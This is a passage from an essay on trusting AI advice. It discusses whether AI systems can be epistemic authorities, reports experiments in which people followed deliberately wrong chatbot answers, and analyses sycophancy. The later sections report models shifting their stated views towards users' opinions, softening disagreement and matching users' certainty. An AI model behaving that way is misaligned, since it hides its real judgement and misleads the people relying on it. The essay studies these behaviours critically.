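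Levy doubts that Goldman's evidence can help novices in disputes that persist. People on both sides already look at credentials, consensus and bias, but they learn about these from institutions and people they already trust. Someone who trusts the wrong sources will apply the same tests and reach the wrong answer. This seems right about disputes such as the one over climate change, where some participants have worked to mislead the public. Levy therefore recommends promoting better trust instead of asking novices to judge between experts. The objection is weaker in the buyer's case, because the buyer can find out whether one of the surveyors also sells damp-proofing.

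The buyer can also ask a third surveyor, without telling her what the others said. If he has to decide before she can come, he should consider what each mistake would cost, since unnecessary treatment may be much cheaper than repairing a rotten floor. Or he can ask the seller to let someone lift a few floorboards.

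## Whether an AI system can be an epistemic authority

Suppose a hospital has a program that estimates from chest X-rays how likely a spot on the lung is to be harmless. In a test on old X-rays of spots that were later biopsied, it made fewer mistakes than the hospital's radiologists. A patient learns that the program gives his spot a 90% chance of being harmless. The formal account requires only a source of probabilities, so it allows him to defer to the program much as a gambler defers to the chances of a roulette wheel. But many philosophers define an epistemic authority as someone who knows or understands more than the person deferring, and the program may not know or understand anything.

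### Authority without belief

Most of the dispute concerns large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, Mizrahi (2025) reports the usual argument against treating them as authorities. On this argument, an authority on a subject must know or understand much more about it than a novice does, but knowledge and understanding require beliefs, which LLMs don't have.

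Rico Hauswald considers this argument in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), the article that Mizrahi criticises. Hauswald notes how much people's dealings with LLMs resemble novices' dealings with human authorities. He prefers to change the definition rather than deny that LLMs are authorities or grant that they have beliefs. On his account, people defer to an LLM when they treat its outputs as signs of the truth strong enough for them to adopt whatever attitude the outputs suggest. The outputs must be reliably related to the truth, but the LLM doesn't have to believe them. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell 2026) adds that Hauswald found cases in which people already defer to things that have no beliefs or do not testify.

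This account seems to cover thermometers too. A woman who concludes from a reading of 39°C that she has a fever has adopted a belief on the basis of a reliable sign. Jäger already allows instruments a secondary kind of authority, and although it sounds odd to call a thermometer an authority, the oddness doesn't show that she should believe anything different about her temperature.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, also thinks being better placed and reliable is enough to make something an epistemic authority. He argues that some AI systems already give people useful advice, make fewer mistakes than human experts, and detect patterns in data that no person could find. People often can't follow how these systems reach their answers, but laypeople often can't follow human experts either. Lange finds it very plausible that some systems already serve as authorities, and he counts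 this against any definition that requires an authority to have beliefs. His opponents can reply that these systems do an authority's job without being authorities, so this argument will persuade few people who don't already agree with him.

His own definition, which he takes from Jäger, also fits people better than programs, because it requires an authority to be able and "prepared" to help someone reach the truth. A program is prepared only in the sense that it runs when someone opens it.

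### Expertise and understanding

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that high accuracy can make an AI system an expert whose predictions people are obliged to rely on. They start from virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by a person's intellectual abilities and character. On their view, expertise requires understanding and abilities that AI systems lack. IBME, a bioethics institute in Zurich, says in its announcement of the paper, *New Publication*, that AI systems can have only weak authority, and only in certain contexts.

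Ferrario and colleagues think that full authority can belong to a person and an AI system together. They draw on a theory that thinking can be spread across people and their tools. If a radiologist successfully integrates the system into her work, the two form a hybrid agent, which can be both an expert and an authority. Her patient should then ask whether to trust the hybrid agent.

The idea that a person and a program can together form an expert hybrid fits a radiologist who knows when the program tends to go wrong. It is harder to apply when a receptionist who knows nothing about lungs reads the program's result to the patient over the phone. If she and the program form an expert hybrid, it is unclear what human understanding contributes. If they don't, the patient hasn't heard from an expert, even though the result is as likely to be right as if a radiologist had read it out.

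Whether AI systems lack understanding also depends on what understanding is. Hills treats it as a set of abilities, such as explaining why a claim is true and drawing the right conclusion in a new case. A chatbot that explained why ibuprofen is bad for ulcers, and then warned the patient against naproxen, would have done much of what she asks for. Ferrario and colleagues could answer that a chatbot can produce the right sentences without having these abilities. But even if they are right, an AI system that lacks expertise may still have authority. Lange treats expertise as a level of knowledge that puts someone above most of the community, and authority as an advantage over a particular person. For example, a stranger with a watch has authority about the time for someone without one, even if the stranger is not an expert on anything.

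### Accountability

Mizrahi gives two arguments of his own against treating LLMs as authorities. One is that if they are "bullshit machines", their outputs don't deserve the respect due to an authority's word. Philosophers, following Harry Frankfurt, use "bullshit" for what people say without caring whether it is true. Hauswald replied early in 2026 in the journal of the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, under the title *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?*

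A person who doesn't care about the truth is usually unreliable, because nothing else keeps his statements true. A thermometer doesn't care about the truth either, but it can be reliable because its makers test it and discard it if it is inaccurate. Developers can test an LLM too, but it answers questions on so many subjects that accuracy on one may be weak evidence of accuracy on another.

Mizrahi's other argument is that LLMs cannot take responsibility for their outputs or be accountable for them. Sparrow and colleagues (2025) similarly hold, in *The Testimony Gap*, that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for them.

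This resembles Moran's view that a speaker gives a hearer a reason to believe her by taking responsibility for what she says, and it faces much the same difficulty that the eavesdropper case raised for his view. Suppose two hospitals use the same X-ray program, and both have seen it give the right answer on 95% of 10,000 test scans. One hospital accepts responsibility for the program's mistakes, and the other makes patients sign a disclaimer. Patients at the second hospital have good reason to object to the disclaimer, but it is hard to see why they should be less confident in their results than patients at the first.

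### Trust between scientists

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, finds a more specific problem about accountability. Large research teams produce results that no member could vouch for alone. A biologist, for example, may have to use a statistician's analysis without being able to check it. Many philosophers therefore think that scientists have to trust one another, not merely rely on one another. On their view, someone who trusts can be betrayed, whereas someone who merely relies can only be disappointed. The biologist trusts the statistician not to invent figures or work carelessly, and the statistician can be held accountable if she does.

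On this view, scientists may use an instrument they don't understand as long as someone trustworthy understands how it works and takes responsibility for it. Koskinen argues that for many AI systems, nobody can fill this role. Their computations are so fast and complex that no human can fully grasp how they reach their results, and the systems can't take responsibility themselves.

Koskinen considers three responses. Philosophers could ask only whether the systems are reliable, or adopt a weaker notion of trust that applies to machines, but that would leave unanswered the arguments that science needs trust in the stronger sense. They could treat the systems as quasi-agents, but scientists would still only be relying on them, not trusting them. Or they could treat a scientist and a system as one extended agent, much like the hybrid that Ferrario and colleagues propose, but the scientist would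 then have to take responsibility for workings she can't inspect.

In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) agrees that science needs trust between people but denies that it needs fully transparent AI. *Of Opaque Oracles* offers AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a counterexample to Koskinen. Scientists can rely on an opaque system if researchers they have reason to trust have tested it properly for the intended use.

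This seems to solve most of Koskinen's problem. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, and they could answer for doing so because they knew what it did to patients. Similarly, the person who vouches for an AI system can take responsibility for the tests without understanding every computation. But she can give less assurance than someone who understands an instrument and can often predict where it will fail, because she knows only how the system performs on cases like the ones she tried.

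### The comparison with human experts

Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, disputes a common argument for trusting AI systems, which compares them to human experts. According to this argument, a patient is right to trust his doctor even though he can't follow her reasoning, so perhaps he should trust an AI system in the same way, even though he can't follow its workings. Boisseau particularly disputes the idea that experts and AI systems are both "black boxes" to which non-experts owe the same blind trust.

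Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the comparison aims to show that AI systems can be sources of authority and trust, not that they are experts. They think it survives Boisseau's objections. They also suggest that an AI system could be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Duede, by contrast, had argued that people have one kind of reason to think an instrument reliable and another to think an expert reliable, and that neither can fully account for belief in the reliability of deep learning, the technique behind most current AI.

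Boisseau seems right that we aren't justified in trusting human experts and AI systems equally just because both are opaque. A doctor's reasoning may be opaque to her patient, but other doctors can follow it and tell him if it is bad. Nobody can do quite the same for a system that is opaque to everyone. But the patient doesn't need the comparison with doctors to trust a system if he has good evidence that it is accurate. He can use the kind of evidence people have about instruments, such as how well an X-ray program did on scans with known answers. With an LLM, he can also do some of what Goldman's novice does with experts, such as asking how it would answer an objection.

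Bell thinks that redefining words like "authority" and "testimony" to include AI systems does little to settle such questions. Most definitions of testimony require the speaker to intend to communicate something, and Bell presumes, for now, that AI systems have no intentions. He proposes that philosophers treat a system as if it were a human testifier, in the way that scientists use models. A physicist can treat gas molecules as billiard balls to calculate the gas's pressure without supposing that molecules and billiard balls are made of the same material. Similarly, a philosopher can ask what would follow if a system were a human adviser, and keep the answer if it depends only on ways in which the system and a human adviser are alike.

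Barnett's point about copied answers, for instance, also applies to chatbots. If two chatbots give the same answer because their developers trained them on the same mistaken article, the second answer adds nothing to the first. This depends on how their mistakes are related, not on whether either chatbot has beliefs. Hinchman's point about the slighted speaker does not apply, because a chatbot that nobody believes has no cause for complaint. Hauswald could fairly reply that his definition picks out reliability, the similarity that matters most here. But people can use Bell's method without first agreeing on what an authority is.

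### Two rules for deferring to AI

Lange goes on to ask how people should respond to an AI system if it is an authority. He considers a view that he calls AI preemptionism, on which the system's output replaces the user's own reasons for and against a claim. The track record argument supports this view as much as it does for human authorities, and perhaps more, since programs don't get tired and have no careers to protect. (The companies that sell them do have something to protect.)

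Lange rejects AI preemptionism because he thinks the usual objections to preemption are stronger for AI. Users impressed by a system's record may assume that it has taken their evidence into account. AI systems can also affect what people see and read, which makes it harder for people to notice that they have been misled. Lange thinks AI systems show fewer signs of failure than human experts, who sometimes hesitate, contradict themselves or give bad reasons. If a doctor sets aside her own reasoning and accepts an AI system's unexplained diagnosis, she has neither her own reasons nor the system's for believing it.

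These objections apply unevenly. When an X-ray program gives a 55% chance in one case and 99% in another, the lower figure works much like an expert's hesitation, provided the program is calibrated. Chatbots also give reasons. Users who defer to a system may overrate it, but so may those who weigh its output against their own evidence.

Lange's alternative is total evidence AI deference, on which the output is one reason among the user's others. He spells this out as a rule. A user should withhold or reconsider deference in any of four situations:

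- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system. For example, the developers tested it only on adults, and the patient is a child.
- There are signs of systematic bias or recurring errors, such as a habit of missing spots behind the heart.
- A comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees.
- The user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. For example, the patient may have just returned from a region where a fungal infection leaves similar marks on the lungs.

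Otherwise, the user defers.

The last clause makes it doubtful that this is a total evidence view. Suppose a radiologist who is right about 70% of spots disagrees with the program, which is right about 90%. The scan is ordinary, the program has shown no bias, she is much less reliable than it is, and she has seen only the scan. None of the four situations applies, so on this view she should defer. If that means adopting the program's 90%, her own reading has no effect, as preemptionists recommend. On a total evidence view, her reading should lower her credence in the program's answer to 0.79 if their mistakes are independent, as in the earlier example.

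If Lange could count her own reading as something the program didn't take into account, the exception for new reasons would apply to every user who had formed an opinion, and only people with no opinion would simply defer.

He could also say that to defer is only to give the output a great deal of weight. His wish for users to combine the output with their own reasons suggests this. The four situations would then be reasons to change the weight, and he would need to specify by how much. Suppose the program classifies a spot as harmless and a specialist says that it is cancer. If she is right 88% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a patient with no earlier view should have a credence of about 0.55 that the program is right. If she is right 80% of the time, it should be about 0.69, as with the two surveyors. Under Lange's rule, the patient has to decide whether 80% is "comparably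 reliable". If it is, he withholds deference, and if it isn't, he adopts a credence of 0.9. Dougherty objected to preemption because it made people's credences jump in this way.

Read literally, the rule is closest to Grundmann's restricted version of preemption, which makes nearly the same exceptions. Lange claims three advantages for his account: it keeps experts in practice, gives a non-moral reason for human oversight, and explains why distrust of AI is sometimes rational. All three come from having to watch for exceptions, so Grundmann could claim them too.

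Lange usefully suggests that a user who has new evidence can give it to the system and ask again. Elga thinks people should treat a guru the same way, and it is often easier to do this with a chatbot than with a chief inspector. Asking again works only if the system handles the new evidence well, and a good record on ordinary cases may not show that it does.

He also thinks few current systems qualify as authorities. To qualify, a system would need a sustained record of accuracy in its domain, continuing checks on its reliability, and some way for users to tell when one of the exceptions applies. Narrow medical imaging systems come close if they have been through rigorous clinical trials and let doctors question odd results.

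### What the dispute changes in practice

If the patient knows that the X-ray program is right 95% of the time on cases like his, he has the same reason to believe its result whether or not philosophers call it an authority. Whether it counts as one matters more for what he can expect from other people. If the program can't be held responsible for its mistakes, someone at the hospital should be, and that person should also be able to answer his questions. A doctor who passes on the result without being able to explain it is in much the same position as Lackey's oncologist.

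Accountability and understanding can still affect what he should believe when he doesn't know how accurate the program is. Suppose he has only the manufacturer's claim that it is right 95% of the time, and he thinks the true figure is 70% if the claim is false. If the manufacturer has to pay for mistakes, he might be 90% sure the claim is true, and his credence in the result should be 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.7, or about 0.93. If the manufacturer pays nothing and he is only 60% sure, his credence should be 0.85.

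Understanding matters in a similar way when a case is unlike those in the tests. If the patient has an old scar on his lung and no one has tested the program on scarred lungs, its 95% accuracy in past tests isn't enough to decide how far to trust it. A radiologist who understands what scars look like on an X-ray may be the better guide, even if she makes more mistakes on ordinary scans.

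## What experiments show about people who rely on AI advice

Under Lange's rule, people should defer to a good AI system but notice when it has probably gone wrong. Researchers have tested how well people do this, often by deliberately including some wrong advice.

### When the advice is wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people puzzles that have a tempting but wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p.

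In the first experiment, 359 people each tried seven puzzles. About two thirds of them could consult a chatbot running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short explanation each time. Those with access consulted it on about half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

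A later experiment with 450 people offered some of them 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and told them immediately whether they were right. The table gives the percentage of right answers in both experiments. The last two columns include puzzles on which people could have consulted the chatbot but didn't.

| Experiment | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
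| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Later, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Later, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand over a limited task, such as long division, but stay in charge of the reasoning. Across their experiments, people who consulted the chatbot sometimes got a wrong answer from it, and Shaw and Nave classify 73.2% of those cases as surrender.

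That figure is probably too high, because it includes everyone who gave the chatbot's wrong answer. Someone who would have said 10p anyway has not deferred, just as the farmer who already agreed with the forecaster did not defer. In the first experiment, more than half the answers that people gave without the chatbot were wrong too. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of deference. If the people who consulted the chatbot would otherwise have done as well as everyone else, its wrong answers led them to solve about 27 fewer puzzles per 100.

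Participants were not obviously unreasonable to trust the chatbot, since they didn't know anyone had tampered with it and may have had good experiences with chatbots. Even a chatbot that was wrong about half the time did not lower their scores overall, since the average of 71.0% and 31.5% is about 51%, slightly above what people scored alone. But their confidence rose from 65.3% to 77.0%, more than their accuracy did, and it did not fall significantly when the chatbot made more mistakes.

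These results give some support to preemption when an adviser is very reliable. People in the first experiment rejected 7.3% of the right answers they received and 20.2% of the wrong ones. At those rates, they would have rejected more right answers than wrong ones from a chatbot that was right more than about 73% of the time, so they would have done better never to overrule it. With payment and feedback, people rejected 7.8% of right answers and 42.3% of wrong ones, which raises the threshold to about 84%. The true thresholds are somewhat lower, because some people who rejected a wrong answer gave another wrong one. However, people who knew the chatbot was reliable might reject its answers less often, and they might choose better when to do so.

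Advice can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose the AI model Step 3.5 Flash because it got nearly all these questions wrong.

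In the first of five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask for AI advice declined 6%. In another, with 812 people, access to the advice lowered the share of right answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9. Participants who earned 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one asked for advice less often, and those with access to it were right 17% of the time instead of 10%. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, and people who saw it declined to answer 1% of questions, or 7% when money was at stake.

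With those stakes, it makes sense to answer whenever one is more than 50% confident. Average confidence among people with access to AI was 73.5, so most of them were probably right to answer given how confident they were, but they were too confident. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was usually wrong, people's reliance on it can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool. That would follow only if the participants had reason to expect bad advice. It may be reasonable to trust an AI model that has answered many other questions well, even if it turns out to answer questions about film costumes badly.

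This experiment doesn't favour either side in the dispute about preemption. Someone who has forgotten the colour of the uniform has almost no evidence to weigh against the AI's answer, so on both views her credence depends on how reliable she thinks the AI is on questions like this one. The loss of accuracy would be smaller with stronger models. Marcoccia and colleagues tried GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly.

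Expertise does not fully protect people from bad advice. In the 2026 study *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 doctors each received 16 dermatology questions. The invitations did not mention that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong. As the title indicates, the doctors became more accurate overall but also relied on the model when they shouldn't have. Anyone who gives a good adviser much weight will sometimes repeat the adviser's mistakes, so this result is not an argument against listening to the model.

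### People with AI and AI alone

If people often miss an AI system's mistakes, they might do better to leave the answer to the system. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, an AI system did alone, and the two did together.

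On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23. The combination did better than people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. A person usually made the final decision.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, though they did not test it directly.

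The hotel review result fits Raz's track record argument well, since people would have done better to copy the AI every time. The bird result doesn't count against preemption, because the AI was not an authority for people who were better than it was. But people's own opinions about the hotel reviews may still have contained some information, which they gave too much weight or used in the wrong cases. A defender of the total evidence view can therefore say that people should ideally weigh the AI's opinion with their own, but that those who weigh badly should follow a simpler rule.

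All these experiments predate today's AI systems. If systems improve faster than the people using them, more tasks will resemble the hotel review task, where the person's contribution lowers accuracy. The size of the loss is less clear, because people may also overrule a better system less often.

Newer studies often report that people do better with AI than without it, which is easier to achieve than doing better than the AI alone. In the randomised trial *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 medical students diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model chose the correct main diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. On one case the figures were 85.3% and 0%. This is a large benefit, but comparing students with and without the model can't show whether the students improved on the model's own answers.

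*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviews 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025. Most of them reported benefits for people working with AI, particularly in interpreting diagnostic tests. The studies usually measured short-term performance on a task and seldom measured what happened to patients.

### Asking the question and using the answer

People can also fail to benefit from a good adviser even when they never decide against deferring to it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK written descriptions of everyday medical problems and asked them to name possible conditions and say what they would do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and others relied on whatever they would normally use at home,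 most often a search engine or a trusted website.

When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so at most 34.5% of the time. The control group did better, at 47% according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*. The models alone were right about what to do 56.3% of the time, while people using them were right at most 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group.

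The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of their conversations with participants, averaged over the three models. Their failure to mention one in the remaining conversations accounts for about 26 of the roughly 60 percentage points between the models' score and the participants'. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the user's first message left out some of the necessary information, and the user supplied more in only seven of those. The models also misunderstood some questions. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

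The other 34 points or so were lost after a model had mentioned a relevant condition. Some participants may have disbelieved it, but others may not have known which suggestion to accept. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they were barely better than chance at choosing among the suggestions. They would have scored about 69% by listing everything the model mentioned, because one relevant condition counted as a correct answer, but such a list would not have told them what to do.

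The preemptionist's advice to adopt the authority's belief would not have helped these participants much, because they often had no clear belief to adopt, or only the model's opinion on an incomplete description. Weighing has the same difficulty, since both views assume that the person has managed to ask the question and understand the answer. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between a patient's own account and a properly prepared case the "preformulation gap". Doctors close it by asking questions. In an older study that the paper cites, doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients.

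Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, with models much weaker than today's. They expect newer models to do better on medical tests but think it is unclear whether people using them will benefit. Improving a model's questions to users might help them more than improving its medical knowledge. Tests with simulated patients may not show whether real users would benefit. When the researchers used GPT-4o to simulate patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did.

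### What makes people defer

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, a person whose trust in AI was one standard deviation above average had about 3.5 times the average person's odds of following a wrong answer from it. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong answers. A 30-second time limit had no clear effect on how selective people were about which advice they followed, although it lowered their scores.

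An AI system's explanations may also affect how much people trust it. Many recent language models produce a chain of thought, intermediate steps written before the final answer, and some products show users these steps or a summary of them. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that this display encourages people to see the system as a thinker, and so as something they could defer to. That alone doesn't lead them to defer, since someone can think without being qualified to, say, calculate a drug dose. On this account, users defer when they also believe that the system is more intelligent or expert than they are.

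Lack and colleagues offer a theory, and their paper contains no new experiment. They deny that displayed reasoning must increase deference. They support parts of their account with earlier studies. In one, clinicians saw an AI system's explanations that contradicted known medical facts, and some said that "the model must know something I don't".

Lack and colleagues see this reaction as preemption. The remark is also compatible with weighing, since a clinician might notice the contradiction, become less confident, and still think the model more likely to be right. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to record clinicians' confidence before and after they see the explanation. Either way, some of these clinicians seem to have overlooked that a medically absurd explanation, like a prescription for 4,000 pills, is a sign of an error.

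Lack and colleagues want to discourage people from asking models for reasons. The experimental evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference, on average, to how well people and AI did together. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the same studies, separating those in which participants found out whether they had been right from those in which they didn't. Among studies with explanations, combinations tended to do better than either the person or the AI alone when participants got this feedback, and worse than the better of the two when they didn't.

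If this pattern is real, explanations help people who can learn from experience which ones to believe. The evidence is tentative, because the studies differed in other ways and few gave participants feedback. But the pattern fits Shaw and Nave's finding that participants rejected more wrong answers when they received both feedback and payment. It also favours weighing over preemption for people who get regular feedback, since they can learn when to give weight to their own judgement.

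### Whether reliance erodes skill

Most of these experiments lasted for one session, so they can't show what happens to people who rely on AI for months. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues as evidence that doctors who repeatedly defer to AI during endoscopy (examining the inside of the body with a camera) can become worse at diagnosis without it. But doctors could also do worse after a hospital introduces AI because the hospital has begun to see different patients or given them more work. A trial that randomly assigned some doctors to work without AI could separate these explanations.

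*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they retained. The effect varied with the students' age and whether anyone supervised them. According to the paper, calculators and search engines saved time without a similar loss of knowledge. It explains the difference in Shaw and Nave's terms: a student with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, whereas a student with a chatbot can hand over the whole problem.

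People can practice preemption without losing skill in this way. A radiologist, for example, can write down her own reading of a scan before she looks at the program's answer and believes it. But if she expects to set her reading aside every time, she has less reason to read the scan carefully, and a busy hospital has less reason to pay for the time.

Whether the loss matters depends on what people need the skill for. A doctor who always has a better program available may lose little accuracy on ordinary scans, but she still needs to recognise the patient with a scarred lung, whose scan is unlike any in the program's tests. In Vaccaro and colleagues' experiments, people generally improved on an AI system only when they were better at the task than the system was, so a doctor whose skill fades may stop correcting the program's mistakes and start adding her own. A hospital could have its doctors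 read a random sample of scans without the program, which would keep them in practice and show whether they were getting worse.

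## Whether an AI's stated opinion can be taken as its best judgement

The estimate from the hospital's X-ray program depends only on the scan, so it will be the same whatever the patient hopes to hear. A chatbot's answer also depends on how the user asks. If he says he thinks his rash is ringworm, he may get a different answer than if he had only described it.

Deferring to someone requires knowing what they really think. An AI system may not have opinions in the way that people do, but its best judgement can be taken to be the most accurate answer it can produce from what it has learned and what the user has told it. It may give a different answer, and a very capable system can do this as easily as a weak one. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for trustworthy AI systems to have falsifiability and intellectually virtuous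 behaviour as well as competence.

### Answers that shift towards the user's view

Researchers call an AI system's tendency to go along with its user "sycophancy". *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) defines the factual kind as endorsing a claim that the model would otherwise recognise as false, because the user appears to support it. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) studies models that answer a factual question correctly when it is asked alone but get it wrong when the user also states a mistaken opinion. The opinion affects the model's computation before it has retrieved an answer and biases what it retrieves, so the model does not seem to be hiding a right answer it has already found.

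Users can also pressure a model into changing its answer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which challenges such as "Are you sure?" made all ten models tested less accurate. It also reports a study of 11 models which, in 48% of cases, affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took.

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) comes closest to measuring the gap between a model's best judgement and what it tells the user, by comparing seven models' independent evaluations with their replies to users. On posts by people asking whether they had behaved badly, the most common shift in all seven was from judging that the person had to replying that they hadn't. On unpopular opinions, Llama 3.3 softened 46.8% of its disagreements to partial agreement. GPT-5 more often shifted to taking no side,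 which it did in 17.6% of the cases where it had disagreed. OpenAI had said in August 2025 that GPT-5 showed substantial improvements in sycophancy. That may well be true, since a neutral reply misleads users less than agreement does, but it still hides the model's disagreement.

Training seems to be part of the cause. Developers train chatbots partly on ratings of their answers, and *FIGS* (2026) cites work by Sharma and colleagues showing that both human raters and the models that stand in for them reward agreement. It also cites Wei and colleagues' finding that a small amount of further training on artificial examples can reduce the problem.

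Removing sycophancy altogether might do harm, because an adviser ought to respond to what people tell it. A chatbot should change its advice if a patient mentions that he once collapsed after taking penicillin. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* argues that sycophancy is closely related to this useful responsiveness, so training or editing it away may make models less responsive to evidence in general. When a prompt contained both the user's belief and a contrary claim from an apparently reliable source, models more often sided with the source, which suggests that they do weigh what they read. On the other hand, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* reports that a plain statement of opinion reliably produces sycophancy and that claiming to be an expert makes almost no difference, whereas a sensible adviser would take a dermatologist's opinion about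 a rash more seriously than a plumber's.

### What an echo does to agreement

Suppose a chatbot answers yes-or-no questions and is right 95% of the time when it answers independently. Its user is right 70% of the time, and his mistakes are independent of the chatbot's. On 40% of the questions, chosen at random, the chatbot repeats his answer. Its overall accuracy is then 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 70% = 85%.

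For 1,000 questions, the expected results are as follows.

| | Chatbot never echoes | Chatbot echoes 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| They agree | 680 | 808 |
| Both are right | 665 (98% of agreements) | 679 (84% of agreements) |
| They disagree | 320 | 192 |
| The chatbot is right and the user wrong | 285 (89% of disagreements) | 171 (89% of disagreements) |

Agreement is much weaker evidence than before, but disagreement is just as strong, because every disagreement comes from the 60% of questions that the chatbot answers independently. Agreement from a chatbot that never echoes the user multiplies his odds of being right by 0.95/0.05 = 19. Agreement from the echoing chatbot multiplies them by 0.97/0.43, or about 2.3. Disagreement from either chatbot multiplies his odds of being *wrong* by 19.

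Disagreements do become rarer. The chatbot would have corrected 285 of the user's 300 mistakes if it had never echoed him, but it now corrects 171. He should therefore take a disagreement very seriously and be only moderately reassured by agreement. Agreement may well reassure him more than it should. *SWAY* (2026) cites research, including a 2026 study by Batista and Griffiths, in which sycophantic models made people more confident without necessarily bringing them closer to the truth.

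Real models do not echo users at random, and they also soften their disagreements. If a model tends to turn "no" into "partly", the user should treat "partly" as stronger evidence against his view than it sounds. A developer who overcorrected would create the opposite problem. If the chatbot contradicted the user on a random 40% of questions instead of echoing him, it would be right in only about 49% of their disagreements.

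A chatbot that repeats the user's opinion can be giving its best judgement. If it would be right only 60% of the time by itself on a hard question, it does better to adopt the answer of a user who is right 70% of the time. But this doesn't help the user, who gets his own opinion back and may count it twice. He needs the chatbot's independent impression, and the simplest way to get it is to ask before giving his own. *SWAY* mentions a 2026 experiment in which sycophancy was much higher when users made statements than when they asked questions, and higher still when they wrote in the first person. So "What could cause a rash like this?" is better than "I think this is ringworm", as long as he still describes the rash fully.

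### How sure the answer sounds

A user can take a chatbot's "90% sure" at face value only if the chatbot is calibrated. But a consistent error does little harm to a user who knows about it. If the chatbot is right 75% of the time when it says it is 90% sure, the user can read 90% as 75%, much as the listener corrected Alice's forecasts.

He can't do this so easily if the error depends on him. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists "certainty matching" as a form of sycophancy, in which a model expresses more or less confidence than the evidence warrants to match how certain the user seems. Suppose half of a chatbot's 90% answers are genuine, but it would have given the other half a confidence of 70% if the user had sounded less sure. Its 90% answers will then be right 80% of the time. If he trusts the stated confidence and makes the earlier bet on each answer, winning £15 if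 it is right and losing £85 if it is wrong, he will lose an average of £5 per bet. If he could pick out the genuine 90% answers and bet only on those, he would gain an average of £5 per bet.

A list of forms of sycophancy doesn't show how common certainty matching is, and users would need to see a chatbot's results on questions like their own to know how to correct for it. OpenAI said GPT-5 showed substantial improvements on a related problem, hallucination, in which a chatbot presents false statements as fact. If a chatbot states everything with the same assurance, making fewer false statements will bring its accuracy closer to its confidence, but users still won't know which statements to doubt.

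### Why a persuasive answer need not be accurate

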